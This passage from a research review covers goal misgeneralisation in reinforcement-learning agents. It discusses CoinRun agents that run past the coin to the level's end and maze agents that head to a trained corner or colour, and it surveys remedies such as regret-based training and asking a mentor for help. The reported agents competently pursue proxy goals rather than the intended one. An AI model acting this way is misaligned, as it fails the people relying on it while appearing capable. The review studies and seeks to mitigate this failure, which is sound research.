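It can still be overconfident about steps that succeeded by luck. If the door in world A opens once in the record, the distance from cell 5 to cell 6 becomes 1, which gives a goal value of 0.99, although the true value is about 0.50. This may be why QRL, the earlier method that introduced this training, did badly in a maze with teleporters that send the agent to random places. On two datasets from that maze, it succeeded in 4% and 9% of attempts, compared with at least 50% in ordinary mazes.

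ProQ did very well in ordinary mazes. In the largest, it succeeded in 92% of attempts after training on long paths and 99% after training on short ones, compared with 68% and 50% for QRL, the next best method. In mazes with teleporters, its success rates were 43% and 35%, slightly below the best of the other methods. But the mazes had no large unexplored areas, so these results don't measure how often the classifier would make the agent give up a reachable region.

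### Imagining goals at the end of stitched paths

An agent can also learn to reach more goals by training on those that stitching makes available. In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) train a model to generate a state the agent might visit later from a given state and action. They use these generated states as extra goals for an agent that learns by imitation.

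The model is trained on single steps. With probability 1 − γ, the training target is the next recorded state. Otherwise, it is a state that the model generates from that next state. If the model has learned from one path that the dining room leads to the library, it can generate the library as a future state for an agent that has just left the hall on another path. The full method first jumps several steps ahead along the recorded path, so it depends less on the model's own predictions.

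The recorded paths crossed at most four cells of a maze, while reaching a test goal could require crossing the whole maze. Half of the agent's training goals were imagined and half were real. The table gives success rates.

| Maze | Imitation alone | Imagined goals from single paths | Imagined goals from stitched paths | QRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 55% | 70% | 99% | 88% |
| Large | 26% | 28% | 97% | 89% |
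| Giant | 0% | 0% | 54% | 54% |
| Teleporters | 44% | 48% | 66% | 2% |
| Average | 31% | 37% | 79% | 58% |

Adding imagined goals from single paths made little difference, so most of the gain came from stitching. The quality of the model also mattered, since a simpler version that stitched without the jumps along real paths averaged only 45%. In two mazes where a four-legged robot navigates by camera images, the full method raised average success from 29% to 56%. HIQL, an older method that plans in two levels, still did better, at 69%.

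Stitching avoids some of the drawbacks of pessimism, because the agent can practise for distant goals without assuming that everything unfamiliar is reachable. If no recorded step crosses from cell 5 to cell 6, an exact model will never generate cell 8 as a future state for an agent in cell 5. A real network could still do so if it fails to distinguish states on either side of a thin wall, and the agent would then train on a route that does not exist.

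An exact model also never generates unexplored goals, so imagined goals don't help the agent in world A until the record contains a step through the door.

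## Tests of goal misgeneralisation: from a wrong estimate to a wrong goal

An agent that overestimates its chance of reaching a goal may waste time stuck at a wall, but it can still be trying to do what the user asked. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent competently pursues a different goal. A wrong estimate could in principle lead to a wrong goal, but researchers have mostly studied the two problems separately, in different kinds of agents.

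### Telling a wrong goal from lost capability

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) were the first to demonstrate this failure in agents based on neural networks, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They consider an agent trained to maximise a reward R and then placed in a changed environment. Its goal has misgeneralised if it earns little of R but still acts capably, as if maximising a different reward, R′. An agent that earns little because it gets stuck or moves at random has instead lost its capability.

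To separate these cases formally, they compare two explanations of a path τ. Either an "agent" produced it while pursuing some goal, or a "device" produced it by following a fixed rule with no goal. The probability of the path under each explanation is an average over the possible goals R or rules d:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d),

where η is the plausibility of each goal or rule before anyone sees the path. A policy's goal has misgeneralised if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt is higher than p_dev on average over its paths.

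Langosco and colleagues checked this definition in a 20×20 gridworld. Every accessible cell was a possible goal, and an agent took the shortest route to its goal, apart from some random moves. A device reacted only to the type of cell in front of it, such as a wall or an empty cell. The researchers then scripted the paths of four policies and calculated how likely each was to have come from an agent.

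| Policy | What it does | Reaches the intended goal? | Probability that it is goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged conditions | Walks to the usual goal cell | Yes | 0.9999 |
| Misgeneralising | Walks to the usual cell after the goal has moved | No | 0.9999 |
| Incapable | Moves at random unless it crosses the one route it has memorised | Only by luck | 0.0674 |
| Robust | Walks to the goal wherever it is | Yes | 0.9999 |

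The calculation identifies the incapable policy but can't distinguish the misgeneralising policy from the robust one, because both are goal-directed. That distinction depends on the reward. The paths were scripted, so the result shows that the definition works on clear examples but doesn't show that it can classify trained networks. The calculation also becomes impractical in larger environments, and the researchers relied on watching where trained agents went.

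### CoinRun and the mazes

The best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random accessible places, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

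A simulated mouse trained to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line was given a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape. The training reward was correct in these cases, but it didn't determine which of two goals the agent would learn.

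Because these agents are not goal-conditioned, their closest equivalent to a goal value is the output of the critic, the network that predicts future reward. Langosco and colleagues compared this output on 950 images from CoinRun levels and found that it was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. An agent at the far wall that has missed the coin will usually earn nothing more, so a high value there overestimates reward.

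However, the critic's value didn't fully explain the agent's behaviour. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest values just in front of the wall, but the agent kept going right and passed through it in all 114 cases. The policy had learned to move right instead of seeking the wall that the critic valued. Even an accurate measurement of a critic's values may therefore not predict where the agent will go.

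### Four steps from an unfamiliar goal to the wrong place

Overconfidence about an unfamiliar goal could lead to goal misgeneralisation as follows:

1. A user commands a goal that the agent has never achieved.
2. The agent's network rates the goal as attainable because it resembles familiar ones.
3. The policy responds as it would to one of those familiar goals.
4. The agent travels competently to the wrong place.

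For example, a user might send an agent to an attic it has never visited. If the network represents the attic much like the library, it may give the attic a value of 0.9, and the agent may walk straight to the library and stay there.

There is some evidence for each step, but it comes from different agents. Experimenters can command unfamiliar goals. The gridworld planners of Zhao and colleagues underestimated the distance to unreachable targets, but the planners had generated those targets themselves. Yang and colleagues found that a network that processed states and goals with the same layers gave similar representations to goals that looked alike. The CoinRun and maze agents travelled competently to the wrong place, but nobody had commanded a goal. No published experiment appears to have followed a single agent through the whole sequence.

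It is also unclear whether an agent has to rate a goal as attainable to pursue the wrong one. Most agents can't refuse a goal, so if the network represents the attic like the library, the agent may still walk to the library even when the network gives the attic a value of 0.01. The estimate matters more when an agent can choose among goals or decline one.

The two failures can also occur separately. If a user commands cell 9 in world B and the agent walks to cell 5 and pushes at the wall, it is pursuing the right goal, and its only mistake is to expect success. Similarly, the agent in Bastankhah and colleagues' unreachable-goal experiment searched the whole maze for a goal that didn't exist. In CoinRun, by contrast, the agent can reach both the coin and the end of the level, so it can pursue the wrong one without misjudging what it can reach.

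| Case | Is the intended goal reachable? | Is the goal value too high? | Where does the agent head? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futile pursuit | No | Yes, if the agent expects to succeed | Toward the intended goal |
| Learning a proxy, as in CoinRun | Yes | Not necessarily | To a different goal |
| The proposed link | Either | Yes | To a different goal |
| Lost capability | Yes | Either | Nowhere in particular |

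The formal definition can fail to distinguish the first two cases. An agent that walks to cell 5 and pushes at the wall earns no reward, and its path looks like that of an agent whose goal is cell 5. The calculation could therefore classify it as misgeneralising. Comparing the agent's reward with the maximum any policy could earn avoids this mistake, because no policy earns anything for cell 9 in world B.

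Removing the wall would also distinguish the cases. An agent whose goal is to reach cell 9 would then walk on to it, whereas one that has mistaken cell 9 for cell 5 would stay where it is. The permeable wall in CoinRun similarly distinguished agents whose goal was to reach the wall from agents whose goal was to move right.

### When the goals move to the opposite room

Zhang and colleagues ran the closest test in goal-conditioned agents. Their agents moved through a map with four connected rooms. For the first 20,000 episodes, of up to 70 steps each, every goal was in the same room. The researchers then moved the goals to the diagonally opposite room without signalling the change to the agents. Each agent kept its policy and replay buffer and continued to train. To reach the new goals, it had to pass through two narrow openings that it had rarely needed before.

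Relabelling can keep an agent's old behaviour going after such a switch. If the agent receives a goal in the new room but ends up in the old one, relabelling records a success for a goal in the old room. An agent trained with GCSL then copies the actions that took it there. If the next 1,000 episodes also end in the old room, the agent gains 1,000 more examples of reaching the old room and none of reaching the new one.

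Zhang and colleagues compared six methods over five random seeds by the agents' final distance from the goal. The results after the switch are curves, which show the order of the methods more clearly than the exact differences. For scale, the table also gives the average final distances in an ordinary version of the task, where goals are spread over the whole map, which is 2.4 units wide.

| Method | Average distance in the ordinary task | After the goals moved |
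|---|---|---|
| GCSL with negative feedback | 0.50 | Returned to its earlier distance, the lowest of all |
| Value learning (DQN) with relabelling | 0.66 | Adapted, but ended further away |
| Contrastive learning | 0.67 | Adapted, but ended further away |
| GCSL with weighted examples | 0.78 | Stayed clearly worse than before |
| GCSL | 0.78 | Weakest throughout |
| Actor-critic (A2C) with relabelling | 1.15 | Stayed clearly worse than before |

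The variant with negative feedback recovered because a path that ends in the old room lowers the estimated chance that the same actions will reach the new goal, even if the agent has never reached that goal. Contrastive learning gets a similar correction from its negative examples. Weighting the examples can instead reinforce the old behaviour, because the actions that reached the old room most effectively get more weight.

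In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave agents a bad habit before training began by updating each policy ten times to always move right. They then set goals all over an open map. GCSL, its weighted version and DQN with relabelling never overcame the habit. Their actions immediately became almost entirely predictable, so they rarely tried anything else. GCSL with negative feedback and contrastive learning first explored more widely, then almost matched agents that had started without the habit. The mechanism is the same as in the room experiment, because every path to the right counts as a success for a goal on the right.

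These experiments show how relabelling can preserve the wrong behaviour, but they are incomplete tests of goal misgeneralisation. A large distance from the goal could mean that the agent walked competently to the old room or that it got stuck at an opening on the way to the new one. Zhang and colleagues attribute the results to paths that still ended in the old room, but the distances alone don't show how many did. The agents also kept learning, whereas tests like CoinRun use a fixed policy. The two methods that combine relabelling with standard reinforcement learning received rewards based on distance to the goal, so their results don't apply directly to sparse rewards.

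Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation either. GCSL doesn't estimate whether it will succeed, so if it keeps going to the old room, it does so without rating the new goal as attainable. The variant with negative feedback does estimate success, but the researchers measured only its distance from the goal. They also point out that negative feedback can't show whether an attempt failed because the actions were wrong, the goal was unreachable or the agent's motors were faulty.

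### Does rejecting unreachable targets help?

Zhao argues that a planner which rejects unreachable targets should be less prone to both kinds of failure. Capability here means how well the agent pursues a target, while the goal concerns whether the target was worth adopting. To judge a target in an unfamiliar environment, an evaluator has to predict whether and how the agent could get there, so better judgement is partly better capability. A planner with a good evaluator is also less likely to adopt a false target as its next goal.

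The gridworld experiments support part of this argument. With an evaluator, planners chose fewer unreachable targets and succeeded more often on new grids. But the experiments didn't distinguish whether the remaining failures came from lost capability or wrong goals. The task also stayed the same, so any wrong goal was an intermediate step that the planner had set.

Zhao goes further and describes goal misgeneralisation as a form of delusional planning, the thesis's term for behaviour that results from false beliefs about targets. This description fits a planner that heads for an impossible state, but not CoinRun, where the agent can reach the end of the level. An evaluator that checks only reachability would accept the end of the level as a target. To reject it, the evaluator would need information that the user wanted the coin.

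### Training on the levels where the goals differ

The 2% result in CoinRun raises the question of how many informative levels an agent needs. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) divides levels by whether they distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, a different goal that usually leads to the same behaviour. In one example, the intended goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy is to reach the corner. If the cheese is in the corner, pursuing either goal earns the same reward. If it is elsewhere, an agent that goes to the corner loses reward, so the level is distinguishing.

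Ordinary training maximises average reward, and distinguishing levels barely affect the average if they are rare. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and 1% of levels are distinguishing. An agent that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average can produce this agent. If every level in deployment is distinguishing, and the agent loses more than 0.5 in each by going to the corner, its average loss rises from at most 0.01 to more than 0.5. The paper proves a general version of this result, which shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible, not that it will happen, since the better policy also meets the training criterion.

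The proposed remedy is to train on the levels where the agent does worst compared with the best possible policy. The shortfall on a level θ is the regret,

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. An adversary selects levels with high regret, and the agent learns to reduce it. An agent that goes to the corner would soon see only levels with the cheese elsewhere. If training brings the highest regret on any level within 0.02 of the minimum, the agent can lose no more than 0.02 on average under any mixture of those levels, however rare the distinguishing ones were to begin with. This guarantee requires an agent that observes the whole level and an adversary that always finds the worst levels.

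Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10% in three gridworlds. In two of them, ordinary training led to goal misgeneralisation until this share reached about 10%. In the third, where a dish marked the usual position of the cheese, about 1% was enough to prevent it. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. The most advanced method worked in all three gridworlds at every share above zero, but it needed the exact regret, which the researchers calculated by solving each level.

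Regret also gives the adversary no reason to choose levels with unreachable goals. If a wall surrounds the cheese, no policy can reach it, so every policy has a regret of 0. An adversary that looked for low reward instead would choose that level repeatedly, although the agent could learn nothing from it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training against an adversary that looks for low reward can also lead to goal misgeneralisation.

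The adversary usually has to estimate the best possible reward on a level. One estimator in these experiments uses the highest reward the agent has ever earned there. Until the agent first reaches the cheese, both that reward and the estimated regret are 0. The estimator therefore can't distinguish cheese that is unreachable from cheese the agent hasn't found yet.

Poor estimates did hurt performance in the third gridworld, where the agent collects keys to open chests. A typical training level had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, and the agent rarely earned a high reward there by chance. This biased the estimates, and the more flexible of the two regret-based methods did worse than ordinary training. All of these results measure reward and regret, so they don't show whether agents with the wrong goal also misjudged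 their chance of reaching the right one.

### Predicting the goal from the training history

Regret-based training assumes that distinguishing levels are available. If they aren't, it would help to know in advance which goal an agent is likely to pursue. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in 8×8 mazes. Twelve agents learned a single goal, such as a red cross, and the other 96 learned one goal and then a second. Agents trained for 3 million steps on each goal.

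The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that no agent had seen in training, with 100 episodes per pair. Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects. Even so, the choices were consistent enough to summarise with one score per object, where the probability of choosing A over B is

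1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If object A scores one point higher than the other object, the agent chooses A about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

The agents generally preferred objects that shared features with their training goals, and shape mattered more than colour. Goals from the first stage still influenced the agents after the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new one.

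To explain these patterns, Brown and Young model an object's score as the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal raises the values of that goal's features until its score reaches a fixed level. In a simplified version, suppose this level is 4 and all feature values start at 0 and rise equally fast. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each. A red diamond then already scores 2, so training on it adds only 1 each to "red" and "diamond". This brings the red diamond to 4, but the increase in "red" also raises the red cross to 5. The agent would then choose the red cross over the red diamond about 73% of the time, even though it had just mastered the red diamond.

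The full model also allows features to gain value at different rates and training on one feature to affect another. It covered 298 agents with a single set of 57 fitted numbers, including some agents trained with a distracting object in the maze. When fitted only to agents trained in one stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order seems to have a fairly small effect overall.

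These results make it more plausible that an agent will treat an unfamiliar goal like a familiar one that shares its features. But the agents received no command, and the scores measure which object an agent prefers, not its estimate of the chance of reaching that object. An agent could expect to reach an object easily and still avoid it because training gave it no reason to want it. All the agents used the same type of network, with one random seed each, so other designs may favour other features.

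### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

An agent that can detect unfamiliar situations could ask for help before pursuing the wrong goal. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. An agent trained with the coin at the end of the level could ask for help at any step, and an expert agent trained with randomly placed coins would then choose the action.

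Five of the methods used the agent's uncertainty about its next action. For example, the agent might ask for help if the probability of its most likely action was lower than it had been in 80% of training steps. Across 1,000 levels, the agent did better with each of these methods than it did without help. But it rarely asked for help when it came to the coin. It usually wasn't uncertain enough to ask until it reached the far wall, and by then it had already missed the coin.

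The researchers also had the agent ask for help when an anomaly detector flagged an observation as unlike those seen in training. This worked better, especially when the detector used the agent's internal representation instead of the raw image. But asking at random moments did about as well as the best detector and clearly better than the five methods based on action uncertainty. Random requests probably helped because they were spread over the whole level, so the expert could often step in before the agent passed the coin.

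To see how much better a method could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two further networks on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. Both did far better than asking at random. The network that received the raw image asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one that received the agent's internal representation asked in 6.1% of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't. It seemed to ask near ledges, where coins were often found. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's representation doesn't include the coin at all.

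Langosco and colleagues found a hint of the opposite in their agents. Even those that had only seen the coin at the end of the level missed it slightly less often in the test than a policy that couldn't see it would, so the coin may have had a weak influence on the policy. In either case, an agent that represents the coin poorly has little basis for noticing that the coin has moved.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring an agent's confidence, but uncertainty about the next action is different from uncertainty about reaching the goal. An agent at a fork with two equally good routes to the kitchen may be completely uncertain which way to turn, although it is sure to arrive. In world B, an agent with no chance of reaching cell 9 may still assign a probability of 99% to pushing at the wall.
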